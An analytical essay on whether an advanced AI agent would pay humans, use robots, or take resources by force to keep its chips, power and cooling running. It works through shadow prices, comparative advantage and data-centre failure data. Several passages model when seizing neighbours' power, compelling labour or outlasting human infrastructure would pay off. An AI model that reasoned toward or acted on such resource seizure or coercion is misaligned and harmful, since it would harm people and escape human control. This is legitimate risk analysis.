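# Whether an advanced AI would trade with humans for scarce compute, power and upkeep

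## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on chips, electricity, cooling equipment and buildings, and people still make, supply and repair nearly all of it. Upkeep is the work and parts needed to keep chips, power and buildings running and to replace whatever wears out. Whether a much more capable system would keep paying people for upkeep is an open question in the study of AI risk. An agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out its own actions in pursuit of an aim, might prefer to hire people, build machines that replace them, or take what it needs by force. Much of the answer depends on fairly ordinary economics, namely how much one more hour of human work would advance the agent's aim and what resources the agent would need to get the same work done another way.

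### One failed power supply

NVIDIA's DGX H100 server has six power supplies. If one fails, an agent running on the server could find out through software alone. According to NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement* instructions, one typed command lists the health of every supply, and a web page shows the sensor readings. But somebody has to unplug the cord, pull out the old unit and slide in the new one by hand. Once the old unit is out, the new one should be in place in less than 30 seconds, especially if the machine is running, because the gap disturbs the airflow. The new unit must come from the same manufacturer as the other five, and the owner has to request it from NVIDIA's support desk.

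The agent has four options: buy the work, provide it itself, take or compel it, or do without.

Data centres already buy repair work, though the buyer is a company. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft Research, describe the routine in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*. Software detects a fault and writes a ticket identifying the part and its location, and a skilled technician usually makes the repair within days, or within hours if the ticket has high priority. An agent could also hire people directly. The nearest thing to a market for that is RentAHuman, a website that drew press attention in 2026 as a place where AI agents could hire humans. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from a snapshot taken on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from that site, and found that 48.5% called for action in the physical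 world. But only 72 listings, from just 20 display names, were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and the labels come from users or the platform. The site is therefore decent evidence that people can advertise physical jobs this way, but weak evidence that agents buy many of them. YeckehZaare also found that 37.1% of the listings wanted a photograph as proof. A remote buyer has to arrange for the work to be checked as well as done. Replacing the power supply is easy to check because the server's own sensors show whether the swap succeeded.

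Self-provision means the agent does its upkeep with its own machines, without human work. Hong and colleagues built early versions of such machines for network repairs. One robot unplugs and reseats transceivers, the small modules that connect a cable to a switch. Another cleans the ends of optical fibres. It inspects an eight-fibre cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and calls for human help when it cannot confirm that the fibre is clean. Their scale of automation runs from Level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to Level 4, where every repair in the building happens without supervision, and in 2024 they found even the basic robotics for Levels 1 and 2 hard. Two years later, the work had advanced only a little. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes two-armed robots that handle cables in Iowa under human supervision, and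 TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* adds that the machines are still slower than technicians. None of these robots makes a power supply, so an agent that owned one of the robots would still have to get that part from somewhere, and the same four options apply to the factory that makes it.

Taking or compelling covers theft, threats and fraud. An agent can steal goods, such as a spare power supply, but to get a repair without paying, it has to make a person do the work.

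The agent could also do without the repair. This server runs at full capacity on four power supplies, so its output stays the same after one failure, or even two, and ignoring the first fault only reduces the safety margin. A third failure leaves fewer than four, and NVIDIA's instructions are then to switch the server off. NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement* for the newer GB200 rack explains that it also carries spare supplies, and that a technician can swap any one of them while at least four of the rack's power shelves are healthy. Going without a repair is this easy only when spares are already installed, and some parts don't have them. Hong and colleagues point out that a single failed network link or memory module can put a significant fraction of an AI cluster out of action, and that a spare for every link would cost too much money and use too much energy.

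### Ends, means and prices

The agent can rank the four options by how well each serves a fixed goal. A fixed goal is an aim the agent does not revise, and everything else it wants is a means to that aim. If the goal is to produce as many engineering designs as possible, the agent has reason to secure electricity, working chips, repairs and the technician's goodwill only as far as each leads to more designs. It bears the technician no ill will, but it has no regard for the technician's welfare beyond what the designs require.

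Real AI systems may not have a fixed goal. AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely consequences of advanced AI, says it is not obvious that even a very powerful system would have long-term goals. Assuming a fixed goal is still useful because most of the arguments about trade and force already rely on it, and because without one there is no way to measure how much a choice would set the AI back.

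Once the agent's aim is settled, each option has an opportunity cost, which is what the agent gives up by not putting the resource to its best alternative use. If the compute that steers a repair robot could have produced five designs in the same time, the opportunity cost of the repair is five designs, however small the electricity bill.

However, an extra unit of one resource can be worth more than an extra unit of another. A site might have 1,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt and produce ten designs a day, but a grid connection that delivers only 800 kilowatts. Only 800 chips can then run, and the site makes 8,000 designs a day. The shadow price of a resource is how much more of its goal the agent would achieve with one more unit of it. Here a kilowatt has a shadow price of ten designs a day, because it would let an idle chip run, and a chip has a shadow price of zero, because there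 is no power to run it. Power is therefore the binding resource, meaning that a little more of it would help the agent more than a little more of any other resource.

If the power supply rises to 1,200 kilowatts, all the chips run and 200 kilowatts go unused. The shadow price of power falls to zero, and that of chips becomes positive. Compute, the amount of calculation chips can perform per unit of time, is now scarce.

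The value of the technician's work therefore depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose the broken server holds eight of those chips. On the site with too few chips, repairing it adds 80 designs a day. On the site with too little power, repairing it adds nothing, since other chips already stand idle and could use its share of the electricity. An agent that followed its goal strictly would pay well for the repair at the first site and leave the server broken at the second, even though the work and the skill are the same.

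The subsistence floor is the least a person must receive to stay alive and able to work. A wage below it cannot last, even if both parties agree to it.

### A trade between unequal parties

The usual economic argument for trade between strong and weak parties is based on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other output to produce that good than the other party does, even if it is worse at producing everything.

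Suppose one unit of the agent's resources, such as a day's use of some chips and robots, can make either 100 designs or 20 repairs. One unit of a person's resources, a day's work, can make either 1 design or 2 repairs. The agent is a hundred times better at designs and ten times better at repairs, but it may still have a use for the person. The agent gives up 100/20 = 5 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up 1/2 a design, a tenth as much.

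Suppose the agent needs two repairs today. If it does them itself, it spends a tenth of its unit and makes 90 designs. If it instead pays the person 2 designs per repair, using designs as money, it makes 100 designs, hands over 4 and keeps 96. The person, who could have made 1 design alone, ends up with 4. The agent gains 6 and the person gains 3, a total of 9.

At any price between half a design and 5 designs per repair, both the agent and the person come out ahead, and the price only changes how they divide those 9 designs. At 1 design per repair, the agent gains 8 and the person gains 1, while at 4 designs the agent gains 2 and the person gains 7. Below half a design, the person would do better to stop repairing and make designs, and above 5 the agent would do better to do its own repairs.

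The subsistence floor can prevent this trade. If the person needs the equivalent of 3 designs a day to live, two repairs have to bring in at least that much, so the lowest workable price rises from 0.5 to 1.5 designs per repair, still well below the agent's maximum of 5. If the person needs 12 designs a day, the lowest workable price is 6 and there is no deal, even though the comparative advantage has not changed. Comparative advantage ensures that some price is better for both sides than no trade, but a person may be unable to live on any such price.

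The example also assumes that both parties go on existing, since the only alternative to trade it considers is that each carries on without the other. It assumes that each keeps what they own, including the person's time, food and energy. It also assumes that either can refuse to trade, and the floor of half a design holds only because the person can refuse a worse offer.

The trade argument also assumes, less obviously, that the agent has a fixed quantity of resources. In the discussion of *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a forum post supporting the argument, its defender asks whether critics would accept the argument if powerful systems could not modify, improve or copy themselves. The question is fair, because an agent that can cheaply add more chips and robots gives up less and less by doing its own repairs.

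### Where the question comes from

People started to work through sums like these because of two replies to the fear that a powerful AI would destroy or dispossess humanity.

One reply is that the AI would trade with people instead. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. The post then argues that the AI would much prefer to seize the person's energy, and that it would trade only where people already have protection.

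A common objection to the idea that an advanced AI would trade with humans is that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this objection is mostly wrong about the reason. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes or the outsides of tall buildings, and nobody can force them to do it. She guesses that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5, well under what a human cleaner charges. Such a deal would cover the colony's food and still benefit both sides. On her account, it fails because people cannot tell ants what they want or hold them to an agreement, an obstacle that would not arise between an AI and humans. Grace grants that ants can do many things people cannot, and that people may at some point lose that advantage over AI. Her figures are rough, but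 the argument only requires that the work be worth more than the food the worker eats.

The second reply is that an AI that killed the people who maintain it would destroy itself. AI Impacts and the forum post *The AI apocalypse myth* both argue this. An analysis in Scientific American lists the ability to operate without human support among four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. Critics answer that the dependence lasts only until machines can do the upkeep.

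The two replies are easy to confuse, and neither covers all four options. The trade reply compares buying with self-provision but leaves out taking. The suicide reply shows that the agent needs somebody to do the work, but not that it would pay them.

### The order of the steps

To judge what a particular agent would do, we first need to know its goal and what it would want more of to reach it. We also need to know what its infrastructure requires to keep running and who can supply it. We can then price human work against the agent's own resources and see how that price changes depending on whether chips, power or labour is scarce. The agent would have reason to use force only if taking were better than buying, and that comparison requires a price. As robots improve, the agent may eventually be able to maintain itself for less than any wage a person could live on. The behaviour of present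 agents offers an imperfect check on this reasoning, because none of them yet runs its own upkeep.

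## Working out what the agent wants more of

Suppose an agent controls 1,000 racks of chips, 80 megawatts (MW) of power and 1,500 technician-hours a month. A running rack draws 100 kilowatts (kW) and needs 2 technician-hours of upkeep a month. Every rack advances the agent's goal by the same amount for each month it runs. The agent has to decide how many racks to run and which resource it would most like to have more of.

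### The allocation problem

If x is the number of racks running, the agent wants x to be as large as possible within three limits:

- power: 100x ≤ 80,000 kW
- upkeep: 2x ≤ 1,500 hours
- compute: x ≤ 1,000 racks

There is enough power for 800 racks but only enough upkeep for 750, so 750 racks run, and 250 racks and 5 MW sit idle. One more technician-hour would keep half a rack running for the month, so the shadow price of an hour is half a rack-month. An extra megawatt or rack would not increase the number of racks running.

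This changes at 1,600 hours of upkeep, which is enough to keep 800 racks running and use all 80 MW. Another hour adds nothing because there is no power for another rack. With more than 1,600 hours, power is the binding resource, and each extra kilowatt adds a hundredth of a rack-month. At exactly 1,600, neither an extra hour nor an extra kilowatt helps on its own, but losing either would reduce the compute available.

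A shadow price measures only the value of the next unit. An agent with 1,700 hours of human work would pay nothing for another hour and could lose 100 of them with no effect. But if it lost all 1,700, no racks could keep running. So the next hour of human work can have a price of zero even when the agent still needs people.

The shadow prices also have to add up. Let p be the price of a kilowatt, h the price of an hour and r the price of a rack, all in rack-months. Then for the racks that run:

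1 = 100p + 2h + r

The agent would gain by running another rack if a rack-month were worth more than the resources it uses, or by shutting one down and using the resources elsewhere if it were worth less. A resource that isn't fully used has a price of zero, so here p and r are zero and h is 0.5. As a check, 1,500 hours at 0.5 each are worth 750 rack-months, which is the site's whole output.

### Splitting one resource between several uses

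Technicians usually have more than one job. Suppose the agent splits the 1,500 hours between two halls. Technicians fix the worst faults first, so each extra hour in a hall adds fewer designs than the one before. Hall A produces 60√a designs from a hours of work, and hall B produces 30√b designs from b hours.

With 750 hours in each hall, the last hour adds about 1.10 designs in A and 0.55 in B, so moving an hour from B to A gains about half a design. The agent should keep moving hours until the last hour used in each hall adds the same amount. This happens at 1,200 hours in A and 300 in B, where the last hour in each adds 0.87 designs. Total output rises from about 2,465 designs to 2,598.

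In general, when an agent has divided a resource as well as it can, the last unit adds the same amount in every use that gets any. Otherwise, the agent could gain by moving some from one use to another. That shared amount is the shadow price, which is how much one extra unit would add. Here, an extra hour in either hall would add 0.87 designs. A use whose first hour would add less than that gets no hours.

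In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) applies the rule to self-improving AI and calls it the "Resource Balance Principle". His example is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly bigger heart would help the body more than slightly bigger lungs, the heart should take space from the lungs until a little more room would help each equally. He expects a self-improving system to rebalance itself this way early on and to manage its memory by the same principle, keeping full records of rare but important events and compressing or forgetting the rest.

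The principle is sound, but it only requires one resource to yield the same across its uses. Different resources can still differ in value. On the rack site, an hour of upkeep is worth half a rack-month, while a kilowatt is worth nothing. Those values could move closer together only if the agent could turn power into upkeep.

### When one resource can replace another

Repair robots are one such way. Imagine that the agent can run a rack with robots doing most of the upkeep. The rack then needs only half a technician-hour a month, but it takes 150 kW, because the robots and the computers that steer them use power too. (This leaves out the cost of building the robots.)

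With 1,500 technician-hours, the best plan is to run 740 racks the ordinary way and 40 with robots. That uses exactly 80 MW and 1,500 hours and brings the total to 780 racks. Both resources are now scarce, and both kinds of rack have to pay for what they use:

- ordinary racks: 1 = 100p + 2h
- racks with robots: 1 = 150p + 0.5h

The solution is p = 0.006 and h = 0.2. An hour of human work is now worth 0.2 rack-months to the agent, down from 0.5, and a megawatt, which used to be worth nothing, is now worth 6 rack-months. Human work still has value to the agent, but the robots limit how much the agent would give up for it.

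However, the robots have the opposite effect when technicians are very scarce:

| Technician-hours a month | Racks running without robots | Value of one more hour | Racks running with robots available | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 400 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 750 | 0.5 | 780 | 0.2 |
| 1,700 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

With only 200 hours, the agent uses robots on every rack it runs and still has power to spare. Technicians do only the work that robots can't, so each technician-hour now covers two racks, and an extra hour is worth four times as much as it was without robots. Partial automation therefore raises the value of the remaining human work when the agent has few people and that work limits how many racks it can run.

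### Resources that humans hold

People own most of the power, land and materials an agent might want to acquire. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to prove when an agent would pursue such resources. The title refers to the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as money or energy.

The paper's model divides the universe into separate regions. The agent acts in each one, and its actions can consume resources or produce new ones to use in other regions. It scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and always finds the plan with the highest total. The case that matters here is a region where people live and whose state doesn't affect the agent's score.

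The proofs rely on a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that produces new resources without permanently using any up. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. The formal definition is stricter than this example, since every step has to return whatever it used, and building a panel doesn't do that.

The first theorem shows that if the resources an agent's best plan leaves spare are enough for a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about, then at least one of its best plans takes new resources there. This result is weak because leaving the region alone may be just as good. The second theorem is stronger and shows that every best plan takes something from the region if the extra resources would let the agent achieve more. The third extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere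 than it could lose there.

On the rack site, suppose the neighbours own another 10 MW and the agent could take it without giving anything up. With 1,500 technician-hours, the agent has no use for the extra power, so only the first theorem applies and taking it is optional. With 2,000 hours, the agent could use it to run another 100 racks, and every best plan takes it. The neighbours' power is therefore at risk only when the agent has enough technician-hours to use it.

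Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent like theirs would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force or other means. They also argue that the far greater supply of energy in space wouldn't by itself lead a powerful system to leave Earth alone, because the system could take both. It would have reason to spare the Earth if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in its plants and other living matter.

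This is a good reply if the agent can always use more energy. It can in the worked example, where energy is the only resource and the agent can nearly always spend more of it on improving something. But an agent short of technicians might have no use for the extra sunlight. This is little reassurance, since the shortage might not last.

The model has a more serious limitation on the question of upkeep, because its agent never has to maintain itself. It stands outside its environment and doesn't wear out, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that they can represent its survival only crudely. The model's regions hold stocks of resources, but a technician's future work isn't a stock that anyone can take now. I think the theorems are good evidence about energy and matter but much weaker evidence about labour.

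### Goals that the agent can finish

Every price so far is based on the assumption that another rack-month always helps the agent. If the agent instead wants to finish a job that needs only 600 racks a month, 60 MW and 1,200 hours are enough, and the shadow price of anything beyond that is zero.

That is strictly true only if the agent is sure of success. Suppose there is a 5% chance that faults will leave it short of its goal, and 100 more hours of preventive work would cut that chance to 2%. Those hours add an average of 0.03 percentage points each to the chance of success, and further hours would probably add less. So the agent still wants more upkeep, but it wouldn't give up much to get it.

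A goal can also have a ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches, for instance if each extra 100 rack-months is worth half as much as the last. Such an agent always wants more, but eventually it would give up very little to get it. Omohundro considers giving systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, but thinks they would still be under pressure to acquire more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worry that an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold could meet it by building a second, powerful agent without such limits. At the other extreme, LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which another megawatt would not help.

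The goal also affects which kind of resource the agent prefers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares agents that are "easy to please", because they find most outcomes nearly ideal, with agents that are "hard to please". In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An easy-to-please agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out, which makes success certain instead of 11/12 likely. A hard-to-please agent that likes only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance, which makes success 1/4 likely instead of 1/9. On the rack site, the easy-to-please agent would tend to want spare parts, and the hard-to-please agent whatever raises its chance of a rare success.

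### Deadlines and patience

Upkeep is an investment, because the agent spends resources on it now and benefits later. Its value therefore depends on how much time the agent has left to benefit. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, treats a fixed deadline as a feature of the agent's goal and defines it partly by the condition that nothing the agent does after the deadline affects how well it has done.

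Suppose an agent has 100 working racks and a deadline three months away. Servicing a rack means switching it off for a while, which cuts its output that month by a tenth. Without servicing, 5% of the racks fail for good at the end of each month. If the agent services every rack, it gets 90 rack-months of output each month, or 270 in total. If it services none, it gets 100, then 95, then 90.25, or about 285 in total, so it gets more output by the deadline if it lets its hardware decay.

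With twelve months to go, never servicing yields only about 919 rack-months, and servicing every month yields 1,080. The best plan is to service for nine months and then stop, which yields about 1,095. Servicing a rack reduces its output by 0.1 rack-months and avoids a 5% chance of losing everything it would still produce, so servicing is worthwhile only if that future output is more than 2 rack-months. In the third-last month, it is only 1.95. Even an agent that has looked after its machines carefully for years would therefore stop servicing them near the end, and would stop paying technicians too.

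Many goals have no deadline, but later results count for less. The discount factor is the weight of a result one month away compared with the same result today. Servicing these racks is worthwhile if the factor is above about 0.69. At that factor, an agent gives a result a year away only about 1% of its full weight, so ordinary impatience wouldn't lead it to neglect the machines, though a hard deadline would.

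Some ways of discounting also make an agent change its plans. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe which ones do, and show that an agent that knows its plans will change can still follow a rational policy. For example, an agent that gives every later month half the weight of the current one might skip servicing now and plan to do it next month. When next month comes, the burden is immediate again, so the agent skips servicing again.

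It is less clear whether patience makes an agent grab resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that agents will prefer to acquire things early, because they can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses a conjecture by Alexander Turner and colleagues that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and objects that they give little argument for it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if an agent doesn't discount the future at all, staying put preserves at least as much power as any other move, because the agent loses nothing by waiting. But real hardware wears out over time, so an agent that depends on upkeep does lose something by waiting.

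Running low on resources can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents that must stop when their resources run out. When resources are low, agents with a long time ahead generally avoid risks, while those with little time left take them, partly because they can't lose more than they have. The model includes only one resource and assumes that the agent knows all the odds, so it is a rough guide at best to a site that needs chips, power and repairs together.

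### Two common errors

Intelligence does not remove scarcity. People commonly assume it does, usually in forecasts that list what a very capable system would build but not the power, parts or labour it would use. Suppose a rack-month yields 1,000 designs, and an hour of a technician's upkeep on the original site is worth half a rack-month, or 500 designs. If the agent doubles the yield by writing better software, that hour is worth 1,000 designs, so the technician becomes more valuable to the agent as it becomes more capable.

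Intelligence can also reduce the upkeep each rack needs. If the agent halves it to one hour, 1,500 technician hours would be enough for 1,500 racks, but the site has power for only 800. The agent gains 50 racks and then wants more power instead of more technicians. Omohundro expects advanced systems to try to make every joule and atom count, which they would have no reason to do if nothing were scarce.

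The other error is to assume that every goal makes every resource worth having. People make it when they conclude that an agent will take all the energy because energy is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims: that something would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An agent with a single fixed goal cares about nothing else, so for that agent the second claim follows much more easily from the first, but how much it will pursue remains an open question.

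Tarsney proves that an agent with almost any goal would prefer a position that widens its options in every direction. He suggests that money, energy and compute can widen its options this way, but admits that this claim takes quite a bit of idealisation. At the rack site, extra power has no direct use until more technicians arrive.

Even so, the agent might be able to trade its idle power. If somebody would give 400 technician-hours for a month's use of 1 MW, the agent could sell a month's use of 0.25 MW for 100 technician-hours and go from 750 racks to 797. Before concluding that an agent has no use for a resource, we need to check whether the agent could sell the resource, store it or convert it into something else the agent lacks.

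## What the infrastructure needs to keep running

On the rack site, technicians did all the human work. A real data centre also depends on people who never enter the building, such as power plant operators, tanker drivers and chip factory staff. If all of them stopped work, the chips would probably last for years, but some of the equipment around them would not. Which human work an agent could least do without depends on what each layer needs from people, what fails first and how long each layer would run unattended.

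### Chips and servers

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and in a big enough group some are always failing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware-related faults caused 78% of the interruptions. The GPUs' memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, while network switches and cables accounted for 5.3% and cooling for 0.3%.

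Many of these interruptions required no physical work at the time. Software often found the faulty server and removed it from the job, and a reboot usually fixed operating system faults. Numerical errors were harder to diagnose, because a chip can give wrong answers without triggering an alert. Meta's engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. A capable agent could probably do these investigations itself, since they consist of running tests and comparing results, but it would still need a person or machine to replace the faulty part.

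Most faults don't require a new part, though. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs. Only eight required a replacement: five processors, two network cards and a single GPU. A restart or reboot typically fixed the rest.

People also make faults rarer. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose engineers cut its daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, mainly by targeting recurring problems.

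AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, while a popular claim puts it at three years at most. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that claim to a tweet quoting an anonymous Google architect, apparently from a paid interview. He prefers the evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled part of its cabinets, over 95% of the GPUs survived three years. At six years, survival there was still above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst.

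*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much more pessimistic figure based on the same machine. It assumes that 30% of chips fail each year, based on an average of about 2.8 years before Titan's GPUs failed. That is hard to reconcile with the data in *SSH-Net* (2026), in which only 4,220 of 19,319 Titan GPUs, or about 22%, had a failure of either of the two main kinds. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed.

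Owners also retire many chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data centre is short of power, an old chip uses electricity that a newer chip could turn into far more computation. An agent that couldn't get new chips wouldn't have this reason to scrap old ones, so it could keep them longer than companies do. Nvidia's finance chief says that GPUs shipped six years ago still run at full utilisation, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

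Data centres might run more reliably without people inside. Microsoft sealed a small one in a container and left it on the seabed off Scotland for two years. Eight of its 855 servers failed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*, and Microsoft's *Project Natick* page gives the failure rate as one-eighth that of a control group on land. Microsoft had suspected that servers on land fail partly because people bump them when replacing broken parts, and partly because of oxygen, humidity and changes in temperature. The container removed all of these factors at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the absence of people.

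### Cooling

Chips that could last for years can overheat within seconds if cooling fails. In 2023 slides, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, described cooling failures as tolerable for minutes. That margin is shrinking as operators pack chips more densely and cool them with liquid. Schneider Electric warns in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) that dense AI systems can reach critical temperatures in seconds, and lists failing pumps, clogged filters, faulty controllers and degraded coolant among the causes. Schneider sells cooling equipment, but Cundall, an engineering consultancy, gives the same timescale in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*.

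Spare equipment normally takes over before the chips overheat. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, Berti of the data center operator NTT says the company installs more cooling units than it needs, but that liquid cooling has more ways to fail because of its pipes, joints and valves. Somebody still has to clean the filters, maintain the coolant and replace a failed pump before its backup fails too.

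A total cooling failure can also be hard to reverse. In August 2026, the email provider Proton lost all cooling at a site in Frankfurt, and IT-Administrator's *Kühlungsausfall legt Proton-Dienste lahm* reports that the room quickly reached 50 to 60°C. The servers overheated one by one, so the software meant to move services to another site could not detect whether the whole site had failed. Staff had to move the services by hand, and the heat made it risky for technicians to enter the room. An AI agent could have moved the services but could not have restored the cooling. Cundall adds that when the water is very warm, as in an incident in Sydney, chillers can restart and then shut down again within minutes.

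### Power, fuel and buildings

According to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), power problems are the most common cause of serious data centre outages. The faults are usually in the batteries that bridge short gaps in supply, the switches that move the site to backup power, or the generators. Even with staff on hand, half the operators in a 2025 survey had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years. ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026) reports that power and cooling faults in the Netherlands disrupted part of Google's cloud for almost 15 hours in July 2026.

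Donnellan and colleagues also find that human error contributes to nine in ten outages. But people also prevent and repair faults, so an empty data centre wouldn't necessarily avoid those outages. Their report covers few large AI sites, some of which were built quickly with little backup equipment.

Generators can replace the grid only while they have diesel, and a grid failure can itself disrupt diesel deliveries. The grid also needs operators to balance supply and demand, and crews to repair lines after storms. Power plants differ in how much fuel they hold. A gas plant burns gas as it arrives by pipeline, a coal plant has a stockpile, and a nuclear reactor holds more than a year's fuel in its core. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel deliveries, but they do need maintenance and usually a working grid to carry their power. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run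 without staff, so any estimate is a guess.

The building will probably outlast everything inside it unless it burns. Donnellan and colleagues report that major data centre fires have gradually increased and name lithium-ion backup batteries as one factor, though part of the increase may just be because more data centres have been built.

### Spare parts and new chips

Fitting a part often takes much less work than making it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre in space with nobody on board, and allows for 50 replacements of compute cartridges a year. Robots would need about 50 hours a year to make these replacements, but people on Earth would have to make and launch 1.25 tonnes of new cartridges each year. The figures still need testing in flight.

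Donnellan and colleagues describe a global shortage of generators, transformers and other essential equipment. They say that substitutes from unproven suppliers are believed to have caused several failures.

New chips depend on the longest supply chain. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) lists steps from mining high-purity quartz to making silicon wafers, etching chips and building the power sources to run them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machinery that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. AI Impacts points out that each step of chip-making has only a few key players, in different parts of the world, and that much of the knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads. If those people disappeared, chip production would stop almost at once, but an AI wouldn't be affected until its existing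 chips wore out.

The table gives rough judgements of how long each layer would last. The figure for the grid is the least certain.

| Layer | What would probably stop it first | Time without people |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Missing staff and supplies | Almost none |
| Backup generators | Lack of diesel | Hours to days |
| Grid and power plants | Loss of control, breakdowns or lack of fuel | Days to weeks |
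| Cooling | Clogged filters, old coolant or a second pump failure | Months to a few years |
| Chips and servers | Memory faults and other breakdowns | Years, with falling output |
| Buildings | Fire or leaks | Decades |

Spare parts don't have a row because they last until the shelves are empty.

### A cluster that nobody repairs

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs and nobody repairs any of them. An AFP report on SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9% for the GPUs Meta used to train its Llama model. The source seems to be the run that DCD's *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* describes, in which 16,384 GPUs had 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults in 54 days:

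(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9% a year

This probably overstates permanent losses, since a reboot may have fixed some of those faults. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate, one failure per 50,000 hours, or about 17.5% a year. That rate matches the same run if all 419 of its interruptions count as GPU failures, including those caused by other parts.

If the cluster loses the same share of its remaining GPUs each year, the number still working is:

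| Years without repair | 9% a year | 17.5% a year | 30% a year (*GATE*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,000 | 82,500 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 82,800 | 68,100 | 49,000 |
| 3 | 75,400 | 56,200 | 34,300 |
| 4 | 68,600 | 46,300 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 62,400 | 38,200 | 16,800 |
| 6 | 56,800 | 31,500 | 11,800 |
| 10 | 38,900 | 14,600 | 2,800 |

If 9% of the GPUs fail each year, more than half would still work after seven years. The agent could also stockpile spares. About 45,000 would keep the cluster at full strength for five years, if they didn't deteriorate in storage and a robot could install them.

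If 9% of GPUs fail in a year and each server holds eight, only 47% of servers would still have all eight working at the end of the year (0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47). If the agent's software could use only complete servers, it would lose more than half the cluster in the first year instead of 9%. Software that can work around a failed GPU would therefore be very useful to an agent that can't get repairs.

Network switches are shared more widely, but those in the racks are quite reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of rack switches have a critical error or crash each month. Even if every such failure were permanent, only about 3% of racks would lose their switch in five years. Switches higher up the network are a greater danger because they connect whole groups of racks or buildings.

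Some computing jobs stop at the first fault. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a training job on 100,000 GPUs would see its first failure in under half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. With ordinary methods, recovery takes 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the affected group of GPUs and raises the share of time spent training to 80%. Software can handle these recoveries without human help as long as it has enough working machines.

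It can't do the same for cooling. Suppose every cooling loop has a filter that clogs after 18 months unless someone cleans it. At a 9% annual failure rate, about 86,800 GPUs would still work at that point, but none could run without cooling. Pumps would fail less predictably. If the whole cluster relied on one pump and a spare, each with a 20% chance of failing in any year, the chance of both failing within five years would be 45%.

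A power failure could stop the cluster even sooner. If the grid went down after two weeks and the generators ran out of fuel, the cluster would stop with about 99,600 GPUs still working. An unattended cluster runs only until the first failure of something that all of it needs. An hour of human work cleaning the right filter could therefore be worth far more to the agent than an hour spent replacing one GPU, because it might save thousands of them.

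### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

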